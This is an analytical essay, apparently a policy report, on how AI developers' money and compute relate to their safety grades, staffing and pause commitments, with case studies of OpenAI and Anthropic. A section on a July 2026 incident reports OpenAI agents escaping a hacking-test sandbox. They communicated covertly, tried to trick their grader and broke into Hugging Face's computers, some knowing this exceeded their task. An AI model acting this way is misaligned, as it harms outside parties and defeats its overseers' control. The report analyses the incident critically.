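| OpenAI | 2.28 | About 1.7 million | 2 | OpenAI | =4 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Roughly 2 to 2.5 million | 1 | Alphabet | =1 |
| Meta | 1.32 | Unclear, but in the top five | =3 | Meta | =1 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Outside the top five | =6 | Z.ai | =7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | Outside the top five | =6 | Alibaba Group | 6 |
| xAI | 0.65 | Under 1.3 million | =3 | SpaceX | =1 |
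| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Outside the top five | =6 | DeepSeek | =7 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Outside the top five | =6 | Mistral | =7 |

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When there are no ties, the formula is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n³ − n),

where n is the number of developers. With ties, each tied developer gets the average of the places it shares, and one calculates an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.

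The correlation between a developer's index score and its own compute is 0.71. If the two were unrelated, a correlation that strong would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. With the parent company's value in place of the developer's own compute, the correlation is 0.49, which would arise by chance nearly one time in five. Some developers are tied, and depending on their true order, the first correlation could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.88 and the second from 0.33 to 0.62.

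Most of the first correlation comes from the gap between the five developers with the most compute and the other four. Among those five alone, the correlation is only 0.22. DeepMind has more compute than OpenAI, which has more than Anthropic, but Anthropic scores highest of the three and DeepMind lowest. A developer may need a certain size before it can run a serious safety programme, and beyond that size other things may matter more, but nine companies are too few to establish this.

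The results also depend heavily on xAI, which has a rich owner and a failing grade. Without xAI, the correlation rises to 0.80 for own compute and 0.72 for parent company value. One badly run company could therefore account for most of the difference between the two measures.

A parent company's wealth may also matter less than a developer's own resources. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that Google and Meta do not give all their compute to their AI laboratories. A parent also has its own interests. The index's reviewers saw a gap between the public warnings of DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Google's conduct on AI policy, which one reviewer called "largely uncooperative". They also found it unclear whether anyone at DeepMind could stop a release without senior executives' approval.

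Some precautions are missing even at the richest developers. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of the nine had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. These trials measure how much better people perform at a dangerous task with the model's help. Almost none had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so lack of money is probably not the reason.

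### What else could explain the scores

The index rewards disclosure. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company does little or just doesn't report what it does, and that it has to take companies' statements as true. Large developers can more easily spare staff to write detailed reports, which may partly explain their higher grades. The grades for separate domains fit this explanation. Their correlation with a developer's own compute is 0.80 for information sharing but only 0.48 for current harms, the domain that depends most on how models perform and what has gone wrong. In that domain, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a C−, ahead of Meta with a D− and xAI with an F.

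However, staff time does not fully explain which developers answered the survey. Z.ai answered and xAI did not, although xAI had far more money. *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (China Innovation Watch, 2026) reports that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was losing more than $10 for every dollar it earned.

Tests of the models themselves avoid some of this problem. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when a user tries common tricks to get round the refusal. A separate tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents found large differences between them, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, did worst (Whitehead, 2026, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*).

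Openness is hard to separate from size, because Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai all release open-weight models. Mistral told Axios that the Future of Life Institute's approach penalises such developers, since their business customers can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that outsiders can examine open models, while a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else. This is a fair objection to grading a developer only on the safeguards it builds in. But a customer who wants to misuse a model will not add safeguards, and Mistral also did badly on indicators that have little to do with openness, such as whether it has a safety framework.

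National rules differ too. Chinese developers must register their algorithms, assess security before release and label AI-generated content. They face fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. These rules give them less reason to publish the kind of voluntary policies that American companies use to show they are responsible. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese law to make the comparison fairer. It also notes that no binding national rule in China explicitly covers the most extreme risks from advanced AI, so the law does not fully replace a safety framework.

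Leaving out the three Chinese developers reduces the correlation with own compute from 0.71 to 0.58, and the lower figure depends heavily on Mistral. Mistral came last even though it is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI laws in the world, so strict rules at home evidently do not guarantee a good grade.

Finally, a developer with less capable models may need fewer safeguards. When the institute chose its companies in April 2026, DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable. Such a company could reasonably spend less on testing whether its model could help build a weapon, but the reviewers graded every company against the same absolute standards. This could make small developers look more careless than they are. It could also make large developers look safer than they are, since one with a B for its precautions and a very dangerous model may pose more risk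 than one with an F and a weak model.

Weaker developers can rely on this excuse only briefly. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cyberattacks and cyberdefence, was only six to seven months behind the best closed models. A developer that waits until its models are dangerous to start building a safety team may have little time to do so.

### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

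Comparing each developer's scores over time avoids some of these problems. The table compares the July scores with those from the previous December's edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which did not include Mistral.

| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
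| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. These moves look bigger than they are, because in December only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth. Only Meta's score rose, and DeepSeek's fell slightly more than xAI's. The institute had added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and one reviewer, so small changes in score may not reflect any change at the companies.

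Meta's change of leadership and approaching legal deadlines explain the timing of its improvement better than money does. Meta was already one of the richest companies in the world when it came sixth. The reviewers gave it credit for running more tests and publishing a more detailed safety framework, and they noticed that its attitude to the risks of advanced AI had changed after a leadership reshuffle. New laws may also have contributed, since American and European deadlines for such frameworks were approaching and the other large Western developers updated theirs too. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, describes Meta as having fallen behind the other leading developers and spent billions on hiring to catch up, which could have helped if some of the new staff cared about safety.

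xAI's funding grew and its grade fell over the same period. SpaceX bought the company between the two editions. Wayt reports in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on its Grok models have since left. The reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They also criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to create sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs.

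The new indicators cannot have caused the fall, because xAI had an F for current harms in both editions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) shows that xAI's domain grades fell most for information sharing, from C to D, and governance, from D to F. xAI had answered every previous survey but not this one. Part of the fall therefore reflects xAI disclosing less, and its safety work may have worsened by less than the score suggests. Even so, having a far richer owner did not bring xAI a better grade.

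Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, the two leaders. At those rates, each company roughly doubled its spending in the seven months between the index's two editions, but their scores hardly changed. The extra spending did not visibly improve their precautions. However, the index may be too coarse to detect an improvement, and both companies' models became more powerful, so maintaining the same score took some effort.

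Who controls a company may matter more for safety than how rich it is. *AI 132 Part 2 Actively Making It Worse* says that developers under one person's control (Meta, xAI and DeepSeek) seem to do worse on safety than those where control is more spread out (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind). In the July index, the first group averages 0.81 and the second 2.32. The piece also suggests that one person's control makes a company's policies more variable, which would fit Meta and xAI moving in opposite directions. But the comparison leaves out Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which all scored below Meta.

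### Counting safety staff and publications

Well-written documents can improve a company's grade more easily than its staffing. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column published in March, Olson (2026) argues that the leading developers invest very little in safety roles compared with making their systems more powerful. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson estimates that about 373 people work full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That was about 3.4% of the companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000.

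The number of safety staff varies widely around the average. OpenAI had roughly 200, xAI reportedly had two or three, and Anthropic and DeepMind together had the remaining 170 or so. Because of cost spreading, a large developer with a low percentage isn't necessarily careless, but that doesn't excuse a team as small as xAI's at a company with some of the most compute in the world.

Evans cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026. If 200 of the 4,500 worked on safety, OpenAI would need about 356 safety staff at the new size to keep the same proportion. If it added no safety staff, the proportion would fall from 4.4% to 2.5%. Writing for Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson found from job advertisements that hiring for sales and related work had increased sharply at both OpenAI and Anthropic over the previous year.

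Mentat points out that Olson's figures leave "safety" undefined. Companies could differ on whether it includes research on keeping AI systems under control, attempts to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour, moderation of users, or work on public policy. A count of full-time staff also misses engineers who spend part of their week on safety. The figures are good enough to distinguish xAI from OpenAI, but not to rank OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind.

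Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, which began in 2023. Finke then used an AI model to classify each publication as safety work or not, based on its title. By this measure, safety's share of publications had been rising at OpenAI and, more slightly, at DeepMind, but had fallen steadily at Anthropic, which surprised Finke. All three companies grew a lot over this period, so if the trends are real, growth does not consistently raise or lower safety's share.

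Readers' objections make even this conclusion doubtful. One reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on a separate website, which Finke had not searched, so the fall may be partly or wholly an error. Finke accepted the point and planned a new version. Another reader noted that DeepMind publishes much scientific work unrelated to its language models, which makes its safety share look small.

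The same commenter's more basic objection was that developers often publish safety research but rarely publish research that would help rivals build better models. Safety's share of published research therefore overstates its share of the work on leading models, and it could rise simply because a company has become more secretive about everything else. Such secrecy could explain OpenAI's apparent improvement. Finke had expected successful capability research to be published after a delay of about six months, but the commenter replied that it is seldom published at all.

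A third reader thought the comparison was irrelevant, arguing that none of these companies does safety work that could prevent AI from killing everyone. This reader also thought safety teams make matters slightly worse, because they make the companies harder to shut down. Counting staff or papers can't show whether this reader is right, because that depends on whether the research works.

### Weaker promises to pause

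A promise to stop development when a model becomes too dangerous requires a larger sacrifice than any other part of a safety framework, since a developer that keeps it gives up revenue and may fall behind its competitors. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned such promises. These four developers have the best grades and are among the five with the most compute.

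Anthropic had committed to pausing on its own, but now commits only to considering a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to rivals' behaviour. DeepMind has in effect cancelled the commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has also retreated from its commitments. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

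The retreat barely affected the grades. Between December and July, Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B−, and Meta's rose from D+ to C−. OpenAI's stayed at C+, and DeepMind's fell from C+ to C. The reviewers also graded how well each framework identifies risks, sets thresholds and assigns responsibility, and Anthropic's was the most detailed on those points. A large developer can afford to write a thorough framework, but a promise to pause becomes more expensive to keep as a company grows, because it has more customers and revenue to lose.

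Some developers make restraint depend on what their rivals do, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's model. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development of the most powerful AI, and Hassabis has said he would support a pause. But these proposals would take effect only if several well-resourced companies, including some in the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None of the companies offered to go first or specified what would trigger a pause.

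Smaller developers have not kept their safety commitments any better. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have published no safety framework, so they had no such commitments to weaken. xAI's framework sets thresholds, but the reviewers called them "effectively non-binding" because it doesn't link crossing a threshold to a decision about whether to release the model.

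## OpenAI: from research charity to giant company

OpenAI came second to Anthropic in the July index, but a single grade is little evidence of how funding has affected a developer. OpenAI began as a charity with no products, and by late 2026 investors valued it at more than $1 trillion. Its history shows how one organisation behaved at very different levels of wealth, although its rivals, managers and models also changed over that time.

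### A charity that needed capital

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several AI researchers founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. They wanted it to develop AI for everyone's benefit without having to earn a return for investors. They announced pledges of $1 billion, but the non-profit received only about $130 million in donations.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned that a race could leave developers too little time for precautions. It promised to stop competing and help if a careful rival came close to building AGI first. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this promise amounts to low enmity towards a careful rival, which would make the race safer.

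The following year OpenAI concluded that it would need billions of dollars for compute and staff, far more than donors would give. It set up a company, controlled by the non-profit, that could take investors' money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019.

The cap resembled the windfall clause that Bova and colleagues studied, because it limited what investors could gain from enormous success. But the new structure also made the mission depend on investors, because a laboratory that needs billions has to keep persuading them that its models will be worth more than that.

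That same year, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for nine months because it worried about misuse. It had no paying customers for the model, so the delay cost it little money, far less than later delays would.

### The funding rounds and their conditions

Fortune's *IT'S OFFICIAL* (2024) put OpenAI's value at $157 billion in October 2024. Eighteen months later, OpenAI (2026) announced a funding round that valued it at more than five times as much and reported revenue of $2 billion a month. The table lists the main funding steps alongside events in OpenAI's safety work.

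| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Safety work around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | Not published | Slow release of GPT-2 |
| January 2023 | Reportedly $10 billion | Reportedly $29 billion | Pledge of compute for safety research (July 2023) |
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Closure of a second safety team |
| April 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | Reports of shorter testing |
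| March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | Hugging Face incident and training pause (July and August 2026) |
| November 2026 | $11 billion so far | $1.25 trillion | Resignation of a safety leader (October 2026) |

The March 2026 announcement does not mention safety, but this is weak evidence about OpenAI's spending because companies write such announcements for investors and customers. The terms of the deal are more informative. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that Amazon promised $50 billion, but $35 billion of it depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. More than a quarter of the round therefore rewards a stock-market listing or greater capability. Amazon and Nvidia, which together committed $80 billion, also sell OpenAI compute, so they gain when it trains and runs more models.

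Even at this size, OpenAI cannot raise unlimited money. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reports that the company first sought up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. By December it was seeking no more than $20 billion and expected to list its shares in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). A company short of its funding target has a reason to impress investors, however much it has already raised. Madsen found that airlines were most likely to have accidents when they were close to a profit target, but nobody has tested whether fundraising targets have a similar effect on AI developers.

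### The promise of a fifth of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

The wording mattered because OpenAI was growing so fast that it could have kept its promise in full while the team's share of its compute became tiny. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in mid-2023 and its total then tripled every year. The promised 20 units would fall from 20% of the total to less than 7% after one year and less than 1% after three.

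By most accounts, OpenAI did not keep the promise. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute", as Lawfare recounts. Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never gave it the promised share. OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute this.

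Growth can make a promise to supply safety researchers with chips harder to keep. After its chatbot ChatGPT succeeded in late 2022, OpenAI needed the same chips to serve millions of users. Each chip had become more valuable in other uses, so keeping the promise meant giving up more. But OpenAI also bought far more compute over the same period, so it could have supplied the safety team by slowing its other work.

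Leike also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left by August. He described a "chilling effect" on those who wanted to publish work about AGI's risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. He had left the company himself and could not speak for everyone who resigned.

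In October 2024, the same month as its $6.6 billion funding round, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, and the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that Brundage thought neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI.

OpenAI could hire replacements, so these departures do not show how much safety work it lost. Some who left also continued the same work elsewhere. Leike and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman both joined Anthropic (Schulman's departure appears in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). The departures may have made OpenAI less careful, but they had a smaller effect on the industry as a whole.

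### Shorter tests and a rule about rivals

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests. Staff and outside testers had only days to examine some new models, whereas one tester had six months to examine GPT-4, released in 2023. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and keep up with competitors. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

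The reply is partly reasonable, because software can run thousands of tests in a day and a larger budget can shorten testing by paying for many tests at once. But experts find some dangers only after spending weeks learning what a model can do, and extra computers don't shorten that work by much. The report does not establish how many dangers the faster tests missed.

That month OpenAI also revised its safety framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may now adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

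A sensible argument for such a clause is that withholding a dangerous capability from OpenAI's customers may protect nobody if it is already freely available. But two developers' systems can be more dangerous than one developer's, and each company might use the other's lower standards to justify lowering its own. The clause is a response to competition, and money would not remove the reason for it, because a rich developer can also lose customers to a less careful one.

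### The restructuring and the Foundation

OpenAI changed its structure again in October 2025, and the influence of money is easier to see in this case. The terms of the April 2025 round allowed investors to cut their investment from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Investors received ordinary shares, which removed the cap on their returns. The cap would have mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable, but developers would also race hardest for that outcome.

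The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors. It received a stake of about 26%, then worth around $130 billion. The Foundation's safety and security committee can require extra precautions or stop the release of a model. On paper, these powers give people who do not have to maximise profit a strong check on the company.

The Foundation also committed $25 billion to health research and what it calls AI resilience, meaning technical protection against AI's risks. It set no deadline and did not say how it would divide the money. A separate fund gave $40.5 million to 208 community non-profits in December 2025. In March 2026 the Foundation said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year on health, AI resilience, jobs and community programmes. At $1 billion a year, spending $25 billion would take 25 years.

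Growth has therefore created a source of money for safety that the original charity never had. Even 10% of the commitment would be $2.5 billion, about 19 times all the donations the charity received. But the money has only been promised, and the research it could fund has not been completed. The Foundation's wealth also depends on OpenAI's share price, so if its directors stopped a profitable release, they could reduce what it can give away.

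### Agents that escaped from a test

In July 2026, less than four months after announcing the $122 billion round, OpenAI lost control of some of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. It was testing their hacking skills in an environment meant to keep them off the internet, but the agents got around the restrictions and broke into computers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

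METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had worked out how to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to trick the software that graded them. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but joined in anyway.

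METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove confidential information. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. Because there was so much material, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they warned that the agents were often unreliable. METR did not examine how OpenAI had handled the incident, so OpenAI is the main source on why its precautions failed.

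OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges several of the failures. The company had not used the safeguards from its public products in these internal tests. It later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in such a test. Its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though OpenAI had improved them with the benefit of hindsight. One team had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised behaviour in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

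Lack of money cannot explain this failure. OpenAI already had many of the necessary protections but had concentrated its monitoring on work it considered riskier. Like Boeing's managers, its staff had the means to prevent it but misjudged where the danger was.

Rapid growth may have contributed by making it harder for warnings to reach the right people. *Reflections on OpenAI*, a former employee's account on calv.info, describes a company where good ideas could come from anyone and research had little central planning. That freedom may help researchers make discoveries, but a company that tests thousands of agents at once also needs someone who hears about every warning and can stop the tests.

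Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had seen similar escapes in their own tests. The British government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during hacking tests, and only two involved an OpenAI model. These counts make it less likely that the Hugging Face incident was due only to OpenAI's management, but they don't show which company is safer, because the models may not have faced the same number of tests.

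### The pause in training

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirms that the company then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI cited the incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

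The company also began to monitor much more of its research. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the monitored work. If a tenth of OpenAI's compute went to such work, monitoring it would take another 2% of the company's total. This 20% is different from the 20% once promised to Superalignment, which was a share of all the compute OpenAI had secured and was meant for research.

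Cost spreading gives a large developer only part of its usual advantage in monitoring. The developer can spread the cost of designing a monitor over more work and can afford to spend more overall, but the cost of running the monitor rises with the amount of work.

The pause is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes accept a delay for safety, and the company says it came at "great cost". Revenue from existing products probably made the delay easier to bear. But OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, since the agents had gained control of part of its research network. It might be less willing to stop for a danger that fell entirely on outsiders.

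OpenAI paused despite competition, perhaps because the pause was short and its main rival was also slowing down. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so investors might have seen the pauses as a sign of responsible management or as a warning about the technology.

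### A resignation and OpenAI's reply

David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, did not think the company had changed enough. He resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years and explained why in *The Atlantic*. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule.

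OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and improves its safeguards, a method that had worked well for the company. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. An early chatbot's mistakes were mostly embarrassing, but a failure by agents that can break into other companies' computers does damage before anyone has learned from it. Robinson wanted AI companies to plan slowly and use several layers of protection, as nuclear plants do, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

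Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes Robinson calling his colleagues smart and hard-working, but he thought the company could not take enough care while it "sprints from one launch to the next". Robinson also wrote that he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. If so, most of the staff had joined since early 2023, and their inexperience may have been a weakness, as it perhaps was at new airlines.

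OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That week it had shelved the launch of a new version of Astra after the model failed the company's safety tests. Shelving a launch is stronger evidence of caution than a written policy, but it does not fully answer Robinson, who was asking for work that would find such problems long before launch.

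OpenAI has also reorganised its safety staff repeatedly. In February 2026 it disbanded the Mission Alignment team, Superalignment's successor, after 16 months. Later in the year Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, left, and the company placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that safety researchers would have an earlier and more direct influence on new models. In the same article, critics reply that a safety team finds it harder to block a launch when it reports to the people building the model.

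Either side could be right. An airline's engineers can prevent more faults by helping to design its maintenance than by inspecting finished work, but passengers are safer if an independent inspector can also ground the plane. OpenAI has some outside scrutiny, including METR's investigation and a fellowship for external safety researchers that OpenAI created in April, but METR can only publish its findings and can't stop a release.

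### Money, rivalry and leadership

Money affected OpenAI most directly through what the company had to do to get more of it. Investors' terms set a deadline for restructuring, and Amazon's terms reward a stock market listing or a technical breakthrough. OpenAI also needed revenue, so it put advertisements in ChatGPT, and within six weeks they were bringing in money at a rate of $100 million a year. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned in February 2026, warned that advertising would give the company an incentive to override its own rules. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) describes her departure and several others, including those of staff at xAI and Anthropic. Advertising is much less dangerous than an uncontrolled AI system, but the same incentive could weaken any rule that limits revenue.

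Competition better explains the shorter tests and the clause about rivals. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that the race to AGI was a "risky gamble". He argued that laboratories that cut corners can force even one that wants to be responsible to hurry. More money for OpenAI alone might have reduced this pressure by increasing its lead, but its rivals also raised vast sums.

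Leadership is harder to separate from either. In November 2023, the non-profit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. *The Atlantic* later reported that the directors' concerns included a breach of the company's procedures for reviewing the safety of new releases, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*. However, a law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded in 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct had not required it.

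Employees and investors pressured the board into reinstating Altman after five days. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and many of them held a financial stake in the company. When OpenAI was a small charity, its directors had only donors and a few researchers to persuade. By 2023 they had much the same legal power, but using it could destroy billions of dollars of other people's wealth. The Foundation's safety committee would face the same kind of pressure, but far more of it, if it stopped a release on which the company's valuation depended.

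## Anthropic: how safety work changed as the money grew

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. They wanted to be more careful than OpenAI, but they chose to compete with it because they believed a cautious developer has to be large to matter. Anthropic now has the best grade in the *AI Safety Index* and is worth about $1 trillion, so its record tests that belief.

### What the race to the top predicts

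Amodei's "race to the top" argument is that a developer that builds AI responsibly and still succeeds commercially will push its rivals to match its precautions. He defended the strategy in October 2026 in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had listed nine of Anthropic's actions that seemed to contradict the company's message. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply, in which Amodei wrote that the strategy is "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier, and that much of what Calvin disliked follows from it.

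The argument has some force. A rival loses nothing by ignoring a safety method that a small laboratory has published. But if a large company uses the method and wins customers, the rival may lose sales and can no longer tell lawmakers that the method is impractical.

If the argument is right, rivals should copy more of Anthropic's precautions as it grows, and Anthropic should keep making sacrifices for safety. The strategy fails if Anthropic has to give up its precautions to stay at the frontier, because rivals then have nothing to copy.

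The evidence that rivals copy Anthropic's safety measures is mixed. Several leading developers have adopted similar measures, but new laws have pushed them in the same direction. Amodei writes that Anthropic played a key role in passing one of those laws, California's SB 53, when supporting regulation was politically dangerous. If so, its size influenced rivals through legislation as well as the market. Anthropic did not lead on promises to pause, however. In April 2025, OpenAI made its safeguards depend on its rivals' behaviour, and in 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise.

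### Plenty of cash and larger commitments

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd put Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI. Growth has since slowed. Mowshowitz reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the previous quarter, a pace that would multiply revenue by 4.4 over a year.

Anthropic also had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and had spent little of the money it had raised. But its roughly $800 billion of compute commitments equal almost 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If revenue kept growing by 45% a quarter, cumulative revenue would pass $800 billion within two years. Anthropic can therefore comfortably meet these commitments only if it continues to grow fast, which makes a long pause much more expensive than its bank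 balance suggests.

### Six per cent of research compute

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute from 13 to 20 July 2026 and that AI-driven research took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Work other than safety therefore received almost 16 times as much research compute, though some of it may not have been capability research.

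The percentage excludes compute that serves customers. By Gan's figures, 73% of compute spending did not serve paying customers. If all of that went to research, safety's share of total compute would be about 4.4%. The true share is probably lower, because some of that spending was not research. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, so a 4.4% share would be about $440 million, more than three times all the donations that OpenAI received as a charity.

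Safety's 6% share of research compute was measured in a single week in July, so it cannot show how that share changed as the money grew. Suppose Anthropic's research compute quadrupled over the previous year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for its compute spending. If safety's share was 12% a year earlier, safety compute doubled while its share halved. If the share was 3%, safety compute grew eightfold.

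Compute may also understate safety effort. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, includes Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. A researcher can spend a week designing a test or reading a model's transcripts and use hardly any compute, while a training run can occupy many chips for months. A company could therefore employ many safety researchers and still report that a low percentage of its compute goes to safety. But OpenAI's Superalignment team complained about a shortage of compute, so some safety research does need a lot of it.

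The figure could also be too high, because a company may prefer to count work as safety when it also helps sales. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Westover and Sheffield worry about such relabelling and suggest dropping even the exemption for narrowly defined safety work if it proves too hard to judge.

Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the 6%. METR, the non-profit that investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped that check before METR reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators enough access to monitor such figures. Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance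 Tool* (2026) argues that governments should support the kind of audited disclosure that Larsen and Dean propose.

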